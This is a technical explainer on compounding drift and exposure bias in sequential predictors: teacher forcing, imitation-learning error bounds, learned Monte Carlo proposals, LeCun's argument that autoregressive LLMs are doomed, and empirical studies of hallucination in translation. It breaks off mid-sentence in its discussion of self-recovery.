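# Compounding drift in sequential learned inference, and training on mixed rollouts to correct it

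## Sequential prediction, learned inference and the terms used

Compounding drift is a failure of systems that predict in sequence and take their own earlier predictions as input. One wrong step leads to a situation that the training data did not contain. The next prediction is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the system even further from its training data. Language models, robot controllers and neural networks for statistical inference can all fail this way, because engineers usually train them on sequences whose earlier steps are correct and then run them on sequences the models produce themselves. Most remedies add some of the model's own sequences to the training data. They differ mainly in where the correct answers for those sequences come from.

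### Predictors, states and rollouts

A sequential predictor is a rule that maps a state to the next step. The state is everything the rule conditions on, including its own earlier outputs.

Text is the most familiar case. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, called the prefix. In its example, after the prefix "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one word from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. If the program draws "the", the model predicts every later word from a prefix that contains "the", even if "the" was a poor choice.

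In driving, each predicted step affects the next state only indirectly, by moving the vehicle and so changing the next image. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a small network that, around 1990, steered a converted van. The state was an image of 30 by 32 pixels, and the next step was a steering direction.

In a less familiar case, a vehicle moves along a line and its position is hidden, but a sensor returns one noisy reading at each moment. A network can estimate the path one position at a time. The network's state is the readings and the positions it has already picked, and its next step is another position.

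A rollout is one complete run of such a process, and the horizon, $T$, is the number of steps in it. A rollout can come from the model in training (the learner), a simulator, or an expert. An expert is any source of correct next steps, such as a human driver, a planning program, or a stronger model. Control researchers call the predictor a policy, written $\pi$.

Different policies visit different states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has chosen all the steps before it. Averaging over the horizon gives the state distribution of the policy:

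$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

Suppose an expert always keeps to the middle of the lane, and a learner is off-centre with probability 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 at its four steps ($T=4$). Off-centre states then make up 15% of the learner's state distribution and none of the expert's.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

The standard way to train a sequential predictor is teacher forcing: at every step the model receives the correct earlier steps in place of its own. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the practice its name, though by their own account it was already common. For a text $w_1,\dots,w_T$ from the training data, the quantity to minimise is

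$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and every word on the right of the bar comes from the reference text.

*Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that training on correct prefixes follows from maximum likelihood itself and is not an avoidable shortcut. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole sequence into the probability of each element given the correct elements before it. A model with every conditional probability exactly right would therefore also generate whole sequences with the right frequencies. Problems arise because every model gets these probabilities slightly wrong.

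When such a model generates text, it no longer has the reference words, so it computes $p_\theta(w_t \mid \hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_{t-1})$, where the hats mark words it produced earlier. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to prefixes from the data and never to the ones it generates in use. *Improving Autoregressive Training with Dynamic Oracles* (Yang, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model gets no practice in continuing well from a flawed prefix, because training contains none.

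The same problem can arise with outputs other than words. *RAE-AR* (2026) describes it in image generation, where a model produces an image as a sequence of numerical vectors, and attributes part of the loss in image quality to it. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) concerns a network used in place of a physical simulator. In that paper, $\mu_n$ is the distribution of the true physical state at step $n$, and $\hat\mu_n^\theta$ is the distribution of the state the network reaches when it runs on its own predictions. One-step training minimises error under $\mu_n$, but the deployed network gets its inputs from $\hat\mu_n^\theta$.

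Exposure bias and compounding drift are easily confused. Exposure bias is a difference between the inputs a model is trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Compounding drift is a process in which an error leads to an unfamiliar state, where the model makes more errors. A model can have exposure bias without much compounding drift if it behaves sensibly in unfamiliar states and returns to familiar ones.

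Pomerleau's van is a simple example of the mismatch. The network learned from a human driver's steering, and a competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of getting back to the middle from the edge. Pomerleau created these examples with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated the right correction for each. This worked well for driving because geometry gives the correct steering for a displaced van, but no comparable formula gives the correct next word after a clumsy sentence.

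### Why the usual statistical assumption fails

Most guarantees in statistical learning assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a low error rate on held-out data is good evidence of a low error rate in use.

Sequential prediction breaks both halves of it. States within one rollout depend on each other, so they are not independent. The more serious problem is that the learner's own outputs help to decide which states come next, so the distribution met in use depends on the learner. Ross and colleagues set out the difference as two objectives. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert and $\ell(s,\pi)$ the loss of policy $\pi$ in state $s$. Ordinary supervised training solves

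$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

whereas the goal is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

$\pi$ appears twice in the second line, once in the loss and once in the distribution of states, so changing the policy also changes the data on which it should do well. Ross and colleagues note that when the dynamics of the environment are unknown, the only way to sample from $d_\pi$ is to run $\pi$. They also note that the optimization problem in the second line is non-convex (it can have several separate local minima) even when the loss in each state is convex.

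Collecting more expert data does not help with this. Even with unlimited demonstrations from the lane-keeping expert above, the first objective has no term for off-centre states, where the learner spends 15% of its time.

### Inferring a hidden path

The tracking problem needs some vocabulary from Bayesian statistics. Write $x_{1:T}$ for the hidden positions and $y_{1:T}$ for the readings. (Statisticians often call $x_t$ the state. To avoid a clash, $x_t$ is a hidden position here, and the state remains the predictor's whole input.)

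The prior, $p(x_{1:T})$, is the distribution over paths before anyone takes the readings into account. The likelihood, $p(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})$, is the probability of the readings if a given path were the true one. The posterior is the distribution over paths given the readings, and it is what inference tries to reach:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{p(x_{1:T})\,p(y_{1:T}\mid x_{1:T})}{p(y_{1:T})}.$$

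The denominator sums the probability of the readings over every possible path, and for most models it cannot be computed. The set-up is not limited to vehicles, and *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) counts almost any simulator with random steps as a model of this kind. In one of its examples, from particle physics, the first products of a collision are hidden and the energy that reaches the detector is observed.

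Since the posterior is out of reach, practitioners sample paths from a substitute, the proposal $q$, which builds a path one position at a time:

$$q(x_{1:T}\mid y_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1},\, y_{1:T}).$$

This is a sequential predictor like the others, with its own earlier samples on the right of the bar.

A Gaussian example from Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, shows what a good proposal does. In its simplest version, each position is 0.9 times the last one plus noise of variance 1, and each reading is the position plus noise of variance 1. Suppose the last sampled position was 2 and the new reading is 3. The prior alone would centre the next position on 1.8. The best proposal that uses only the current reading averages 1.8 with 3 and centres on 2.4, with half the variance. (The full posterior would use later readings as well.)

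If an earlier error had put the last sampled position at 6, the same formula would centre the next position on 4.2, so less than half of the error would carry over. The formula is exact at 6 as well as at 2, but a neural network that has learned to imitate it isn't guaranteed to be accurate at both. If positions near 6 rarely occurred with readings near 3 in training, the network's output there could be almost anything.

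Engineers use a network mostly for speed. For models without a convenient formula, one classical method fits a bell curve around the most probable next position. Naesseth and colleagues observe that this can require a separate optimisation for every sampled path at every step, and that the added computation can outweigh the benefit. Amortizing inference means doing most of that computation in advance. Engineers train one network on many data sets, and it then produces a proposal for any new readings in a single quick pass, but its accuracy on new data depends on which states its training covered.

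### Weights, sample size and divergence

Samples from a proposal have the wrong frequencies, and importance weights correct for that. The importance weight of a sample is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Suppose the target gives two outcomes A and B equal probability, but the sampler returns A 80% of the time. In 100 typical draws:

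| Outcome | Target | Sampler | Weight | Draws | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 80 | 50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 20 | 50 |

The totals are equal, so weighted averages are correct. In real problems the target is a posterior with an unknown denominator, but the denominator is the same for every sample, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

The correction has a cost, because half of the answer now rests on only 20 draws. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that the weighted set is worth. With $w_i$ for the rescaled weights,

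$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Here the rescaled weights are 0.00625 and 0.025. Their squares, summed over all the draws, total 0.015625, so the effective sample size is 1/0.015625 = 64. On average, each draw provides as much information as 0.64 of a draw from the target.

A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the proposal reaches everything that the target can produce. If the sampler returned A every time, all 100 weights would be equal and the formula would give the maximum of 100, although half of the target is missing. Naesseth and colleagues therefore advise a proposal with heavier tails than the target, since otherwise the weights can have infinite variance.

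The training objective partly determines whether a trained proposal has that breadth. The common choices are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and depends on their order. If $p$ is the target and $q$ is the proposal, the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from the target. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from the proposal.

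Minimizing forward KL pushes a proposal to cover every mode, or separate peak of probability. For the sampler that always returns A, forward KL is infinite, because the target produces B and the sampler never does. Reverse KL is only $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a proposal trained on it can settle on one peak and leave out the others with only a modest increase in the divergence. The choice matters less if the proposal is flexible enough to match the target exactly, since both divergences are zero only at an exact match. Naesseth and colleagues derive their best one-step proposal from the reverse direction. Real networks seldom match the target exactly, so the direction determines which errors they make.

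The analysis of state distributions comes from imitation learning, a line of work that runs from Pomerleau's self-driving van to DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert labels the states a learner reaches. The proposals and weights come from learned Monte Carlo inference, which grew out of the particle filters of the early 1990s. Particle filters carry many weighted sample paths forward at once.

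## How one error leads to more

The argument that errors compound has four premises: a model errs at some low rate, $e$, in familiar states; an error puts it in an unfamiliar state; it performs worse there; and it does not return to familiar states. If all four hold, a rollout goes well until the first error and badly afterward, so an early error can spoil almost all of it.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example that fits all four. A human driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a fraction of a second later. A network that receives its own last action as an input can therefore match recordings of the driver closely by repeating that action. If it then brakes by mistake, its next input includes the braking, so it brakes again and can get stuck braking. The recordings contain no example of a driver who brakes for no reason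 and then speeds up.

### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the argument into a bound. Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a rollout of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$. Let $e$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

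$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e .$$

The proof is short, and Sokolov (2018), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, goes through it line by line. Write $e_t$ for the error rate at step $t$ on the expert's states, so that $e_1+\dots+e_T = Te$. Until its first mistake the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. Its chance of making a first mistake at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, and its chance of having made one by the end of step $t$ is at most $e_1+\dots+e_t$. Now assume the worst, which is that every step from the first mistake onwards has the maximum cost of 1. Adding up over the rollout gives

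$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T} e_i \;=\; T^2 e .$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, the double sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half the bound.

The proof assumes that the learner does badly after an error and never recovers, so the result is an upper bound rather than a forecast. For $e=0.01$ and $T=100$, the bound is 100 wrong steps out of 100, which holds for any learner. For $e=0.001$, it is 10 wrong steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors had no effect on later steps.

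### Two examples that reach the bound

The number of errors can grow with $T^2$, so the upper bound is not much too high. Ross and colleagues quote an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which the correct output is a single binary label repeated throughout the sequence. The learner predicts each label from the previous one, copying it with probability $1-e$ and switching with probability $e$. Under teacher forcing the previous label is always correct, so the learner makes $Te$ errors on average. In use it receives its own last output, so after one wrong label it keeps copying that label until it switches again.

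Sokolov treats this as a chain with two conditions, right and wrong, and a probability $e$ of changing condition at each step. Starting from right, the probability of being wrong after $t$ steps is $\tfrac12\left(1-(1-2e)^t\right)$. The sum over $T$ steps is the expected number of errors:

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e}+\frac12 \;\approx\; \frac{eT(T+1)}{2}\quad\text{for small } e.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, the expected number of errors is 4.7, against 0.1 under teacher forcing. The count can't keep growing quadratically, because it can't exceed $T$. On very long sequences the learner is wrong half the time, so the count grows in proportion to $T$.

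In Ross and Bagnell's example, which Sokolov also works through, the expected number of wrong steps reaches $T^2e$ exactly. The expert starts in state $s_0$, takes one action there, and spends the rest of the rollout in state $s_1$. The wrong action in $s_0$ leads to a third state, $s_2$, which the expert never enters. Suppose the learner is always right in $s_1$, always wrong in $s_2$, and wrong in $s_0$ with probability $eT$. One in $T$ of the expert's states is $s_0$, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is $eT/T=e$. But with probability $eT$ all $T$ of the learner's steps are wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is $eT^2$. For $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, one rollout in ten is wrong at every step, and the average is 10 wrong steps per rollout.

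This works because $e$ is an average error rate. A learner can fail 10% of the time at the one decision that matters and still average 0.1%. Its errors in $s_2$ never appear in the training loss.

### How much a way back is worth

Recovery is rare in Kääriäinen's example and impossible in Ross and Bagnell's. To see how much that matters, take a learner that is either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability $e$ if it is on it, and returns with probability $r$ if it is off. A step counts as wrong if it ends off track. From a start on track, the probability of being off track after $t$ steps is

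$$p_t=\frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right).$$

Summing $p_t$ over the rollout gives the expected number of wrong steps. With $e=0.01$:

| Chance of return per step ($r$) | $T=10$ | $T=100$ | $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 37 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | 29 | 476 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 20 |

Kääriäinen's example is the row with $r=0.01$, where returning is as unlikely as leaving.

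Over 10 steps, the chance of return makes only a modest difference. Over 100 steps, a learner that never returns gets about 37 steps wrong, compared with about 2 for one that returns half the time ($r=0.5$). Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by 70 without any return, but only by 11 when $r=0.5$. When $r$ is much larger than $e$, each error leads to about $1/r$ wrong steps, so the total is roughly $Te/r$ and grows in proportion to the horizon $T$.

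A chance of return can reduce wrong steps more than a lower error rate does. Halving $e$ to 0.005 with no return reduces the 37 wrong steps to about 22, while a 10% chance of return reduces them to about 8 with no change in $e$.

The chain also assumes that the learner gets every off-track step wrong. If the learner never returns to the track but errs on only 20% of off-track steps, it makes about 8 errors on average over 100 steps. If it erred on 1% of them, the same rate as on track, it would average 1 error and errors would not compound, even though every rollout with an error would still end in unfamiliar states.

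### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues give a second bound, which depends on how much damage a single wrong step does. Let $Q_k^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the next $k$ steps if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then hands over to the expert. Let $u$ be a number such that, in every state the learner can reach at step $t$ and for every action $a$,

$$Q_{T-t+1}^{\pi^*}(s,a)-Q_{T-t+1}^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u .$$

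So $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if an expert drives from then on. A small $u$ means high recoverability. Write $e_\pi$ for the learner's error rate on its own states. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,e_\pi .$$

To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues compare a series of rollouts in which the learner takes the first $t$ steps and the expert takes the rest. The series runs from $t=0$, where the expert takes every step, to $t=T$, where the learner does. Raising $t$ by one gives the learner one more step, which changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the learner's chance of error at that step. Adding up the $T$ changes gives a total of at most $uTe_\pi$.

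Suppose a car that drifts out of its lane incurs a cost of 1 per step until it is back, and an expert needs three steps to bring it back. Then $u$ is about 3, and a learner with $e_\pi=0.01$ over 100 steps adds a cost of at most 3. If the road runs along a cliff, one wrong step can send the car over the edge, and it then incurs the cost at every remaining step. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

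The choice of cost also affects $u$. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, because an expert who has taken over does not disagree with itself. But this cost can fail to measure real damage. Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that once a car has gone over a cliff, the expert just goes straight, which is easy to copy. A learner could therefore score well on agreement by driving off the edge at once.

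The bound uses $e_\pi$, the error rate on the learner's own states, but ordinary training measures the error rate on the expert's states. In the chain with no return, the error rate is 1% on familiar states but 37% over the learner's own rollouts. Putting 1% into the formula with $u=1$ would predict one wrong step instead of 37. Measuring $e_\pi$ requires expert labels of the kind that DAgger collects. A small $u$ means that an expert could recover after the error, but a learner that has never seen a recovery may not be able to.

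### When the expert's data cover the learner's mistakes

Asking an expert again is expensive, and Spencer and colleagues set out when it is necessary. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so that the only question is which errors remain after training. (They restate the quadratic bound with the error rate measured on the learner's states. In the original theorem it is on the expert's.)

In the easy regime, some model in the learner's class can copy the expert exactly, so enough data brings both $e$ and the quadratic bound to zero. In the hard regime, no model in the class can copy the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Growth is then quadratic in the worst case unless the expert provides new labels.

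The "Goldilocks" regime lies between them. The learner still cannot copy the expert exactly, but no state is more than $C$ times as common in its rollouts as in the expert's. Its error rate on its own states is then at most $Ce$, and the recoverability bound gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min\left(T\,C\,u\,e,\;T^2e\right).$$

Suppose the expert is off-centre 3% of the time and the learner 15% of the time, and the ratio is no larger anywhere else, so $C=5$. With $u=1$, $e=0.01$ and $T=100$, the limit is 5 wrong steps instead of 100. If the expert never leaves the middle of the lane but the learner does, $C$ is infinite and this lower limit no longer applies. A slightly careless driver can therefore be a better teacher than a perfect one, provided the recordings include the driver's corrections.

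Spencer and colleagues can also remove the factor $C$ if they have a simulator. They run the learner in it to estimate the ratio of how often the learner visits each state to how often the expert does, then weight the expert's examples by that ratio. The new bound is $uT(e+\gamma)$, where $e$ is now the reweighted error and $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratios. The method still requires the expert to have visited the learner's states at least occasionally.

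Spencer and colleagues also trained plain imitators on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert demonstrations each, and found little sign that errors compounded. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the imitator's average score was 4,605, compared with 4,487 for the expert. The weakest result was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the imitator averaged 3,353 against the expert's 4,186 and scores varied widely between runs. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these tasks belong to the easy regime. If so, good scores on them are poor evidence that imitation will work on a task where the learner can't match the expert.

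### Counting whole demonstrations instead of steps

The easy regime assumes unlimited data, but a result from 2024 covers finite data. Foster, Block and Misra proved that ordinary teacher forcing with the log loss can avoid any dependence on the horizon. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem for a finite class $\Pi$ of possible models that includes the expert. Given $n$ independent, complete demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model satisfies

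$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ is the distribution of whole rollouts under $\pi$, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, defined by $D_H^2(P,Q)=\int(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ})^2$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0034. If the expert is deterministic, the chance that a rollout departs from the expert's choices at any step is then at most 0.34%. This limit holds for rollouts of any length because the horizon does not appear on the right-hand side.

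The log-loss theorem is compatible with the quadratic bound because the two results hold different things fixed. The quadratic bound fixes the error rate per step, $e$, as the horizon $T$ grows, while the log-loss theorem fixes the number of demonstrations, $n$. In the three-state example, the learner goes wrong in a fraction $eT$ of its rollouts. Every demonstration contains the crucial first decision exactly once, whatever its length, so that fraction depends on $n$ and not on $T$. With $n$ fixed, $e$ therefore shrinks as demonstrations get longer, because the same fraction is divided by more steps.

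The theorem does not contradict the later premises, so a rollout that departs from the expert's may still be wrong to the end. Training controls the chance of a first departure, and the expected loss does not depend on $T$ only if the total reward of a rollout stays on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1 for a correct answer. The result also requires a policy class whose complexity does not grow with the horizon. One network with the same parameters at every step meets this requirement, but a separate model for each step does not, since $\log|\Pi|$ then grows with $T$.

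### When no model in the class is right

The assumption that the class includes the expert is doubtful for most real systems. A language model cannot exactly represent the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student cannot match a much larger teacher. Let $\eta$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the expert and the best model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues show that teacher forcing with the log loss can return a model whose squared distance from the expert is of order $T\eta$, even with unlimited data.

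Suppose the best model is perfect except on a rare set of sequences with total probability $\eta$, where it gives each of the $T$ correct steps a probability $W$ times too small. Those sequences add roughly $\eta T\log W$ to its average log loss. Training will favor any model with a lower loss, even one that is slightly wrong on ordinary sequences and much worse overall.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a matching upper bound. If no model in the class ever gives a step a probability more than $W$ times too small, the squared distance is at most of order $T\eta\log W/\delta$, plus terms that vanish as data grow. Without such a $W$ there is no guarantee, because a single zero probability makes the log loss infinite. The loss of reward scales with the distance, so its bound grows with the square root of $T$, which is far slower than exponential growth. Leaving out constants, if the best available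 model is within 0.01 of the expert's reward, the trained one can be about 0.1 short at $T=100$.

The data contain enough information to avoid this penalty. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares the probabilities of whole sequences and keeps the error within a constant factor of the best model's at any horizon. It is impractical for large models because it requires a nested minimisation and maximisation over products of $T$ ratios. They also prove that when each step has its own parameters, any method that fits the steps one after another has a worst-case error that exceeds the best model's by a factor that grows linearly with $T$, even if the method knows the expert's probabilities exactly. This result covers forward training, an older method from Ross and Bagnell that trains each step on states produced by the steps already learned. So for some model classes, training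 on the learner's own states does not remove the dependence on length. However, the best model's error in their construction is only $2^{-T}$, so it is unclear how much this result matters in practice.

### Continuous actions

All of these results treat an action as either the same as the expert's or different, which is natural for words but not for steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner estimates a smooth function from $n$ exact samples. Its typical error can be as small as $1/n$, but its estimate almost never exactly equals the true value, so its error rate by the same-or-different measure is 1. The quadratic bound still holds, but it is uninformative when $e=1$.

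Their main theorem concerns systems that look easy to control. The expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic. The dynamics are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with no control input and with the expert in charge. The learner does not know the dynamics and sees only demonstrations. It must also produce a "simple" policy, one that depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise of the same kind everywhere. For some families of such problems, supervised learning can reach a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's states, but the extra cost of running any simple policy is, in the worst case, at least of order

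$$\min\left(1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\; c\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on how smooth the policy is. Since $1.05^{100}$ is about 131, a deviation of one millimetre that grew at this rate would reach 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. A learner that tries to imitate therefore risks applying corrections that push the system further from the expert's path. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies did better at first than random inputs or no input, but worse than both by the end.

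Several changes to the assumptions prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the dynamics are known, restricting the learner to policies that keep the system stable limits its running error to at most a constant multiple of its training error. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path also suffice, even for plain imitation. More complicated policies can work too. In the simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than a plain network. It did better still when it executed four or eight actions per prediction, a practice called action chunking. But if the dynamics themselves may be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth.

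### The claim that long answers must fail

The best-known version of the compounding argument concerns language models and comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In his original post, reproduced in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), LeCun defines $e$ as the probability that any generated token (a word or part of a word) "exits the tree of 'correct' answers". An answer of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^T$. For $e=0.01$, that is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded that training can reduce $e$ but not cure the problem, and that language models should stop generating text one token at a time. In September 2025 he was still telling a New York University seminar that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

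The formula is the on-track/off-track chain with $r=0$ and a stricter score, since one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. It requires that the error rate stay constant along the answer and that the answer cannot recover from an error. It does not require that models do worse in unfamiliar states, and a model that coped perfectly well after an error would get the same score, so the formula has little to do with exposure bias.

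The constant error rate is a strong assumption. If $e_t$ is the chance of a first error at token $t$, given that all earlier tokens were right, the probability of a fully correct answer is the product of the terms $(1-e_t)$. This product decays exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed positive level, but not if $e_t$ falls fast enough. If $e_t$ were $0.01/t$, for example, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 93% of the time. LeCun usually justifies the constant rate by saying that errors are independent from token to token. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, where the interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that generation might correct itself. The constant rate is also doubtful because, under the assumptions of the log-loss theorem, a model trained on longer sequences has a lower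 error rate per token, so $e$ can't be carried over from short answers to long ones.

If only the final result has to be correct, a model can recover from a wrong intermediate answer by fixing it later in the same text. A comment in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* makes this point about step-by-step reasoning, where the probability of error can rise and then fall. In the chain with a 50% chance of return, the learner is on track at the last step 98% of the time, whether the chain has 100 steps or 1,000. LeCun's premise fits better when every token is final, as in a program that nobody tests or edits before use.

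Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats the premises as an empirical question. Miranda proposes testing whether $(1-e)^T$ or a model with recoverable errors better fits the success rates of language models that work with a verifier, a program that checks their output.

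## How much of the failure exposure bias explains

When a model does worse at step 100 than at step 1, its own earlier mistakes are only one possible reason. The later step may be harder, or the input may have grown too long for the model to use well. Measuring exposure bias means comparing the model's performance at the same step when it is given correct earlier steps and when it is given the ones it generated.

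### The excess error on self-produced states

Let $e_t$ be the model's error rate at step $t$ when all the earlier steps are correct, and $\hat e_t$ its error rate at the same step when it has produced the earlier steps itself. As a measurable quantity, exposure bias is the difference, $b_t=\hat e_t-e_t$. The expected number of errors in a rollout then has two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat e_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t+\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_t .$$

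The first part is ordinary model error, which would remain even if someone corrected every step before the model took the next. The second is the extra error from running on its own output. In the earlier example of a learner that never returns to the track, the learner makes 1 error in 100 steps on correct prefixes and 37 on its own, so exposure bias accounts for 36 of the 37. Exposure bias makes $b_t$ positive, and $b_t$ grows with $t$ only if the drift compounds.

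Harder problems late in a sequence and inputs that are too long for the model both raise $e_t$, but neither has to raise $b_t$. Bad decoding is harder to separate from exposure bias. A decoder is the rule that picks a word from the model's probabilities, for example by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding). The decoder doesn't change the model's probabilities after a correct prefix, but it affects which prefixes the model produces, so a poor decoder can raise $b_t$.

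Causal confusion is even harder to separate from exposure bias. A causally confused model copies its own last action, like the network that got stuck braking. Copying works well on the expert's states, so the fault barely affects $e_t$ and nearly all of it ends up in $b_t$. Causal confusion is therefore one cause of exposure bias rather than a competing explanation. It may need a different cure, though. Hiding the last action from the network might stop the copying, but it wouldn't help a network that has never seen the edge of the road.

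Researchers need to know the correct next steps to measure $\hat e_t$. For arithmetic, a program can supply them. Open-ended text has no single right next word, so researchers usually measure how far the model's next-word probabilities are from those of a reference model.

### Translation outside the training domain

The experiments from before 2025 used models that are tiny by current standards, so their designs matter more now than their numbers. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. In these new domains, 33–35% of the translations were hallucinations, compared with 1–2% on medical text. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one system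 translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it."

Wang and Sennrich then trained the systems further with minimum risk training, in which the model samples whole translations and learns to make the bad ones less likely. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another, while quality on medical text hardly changed. This method removes the mismatch in prefixes, and it eliminated about a fifth of the hallucinations. That fifth is only a rough estimate of the share due to exposure bias, because the method also replaces the word-by-word objective with a score for the whole sentence.

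A second test helps explain the mechanism. Wang and Sennrich took random medical sentences and measured the probability the system assigned to each word as a translation of an unrelated source. The correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few words. After that the random sentence was about as probable, so the probabilities did little to stop the system from continuing a wrong sentence once it had begun one. Keeping 50 candidate translations during decoding instead of one raised the second system's hallucination rate from 27% to 39%.

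Wang and Sennrich cite a 2018 paper by Wu and colleagues that had already questioned how much of the error in later words was due to errors in earlier ones. Wu and colleagues argued that linguistic features explain part of the drop in accuracy, which in the notation above would mean that $e_t$ itself rises along the sentence.

### The self-recovery dispute

He, Zhang and colleagues tested the claim directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing. They gave it a 20-word prompt followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words, and had it write 20 more words. The prefix came either from a real article or from the model's own writing. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been clearly better, and the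 gap should have grown with prefix length.

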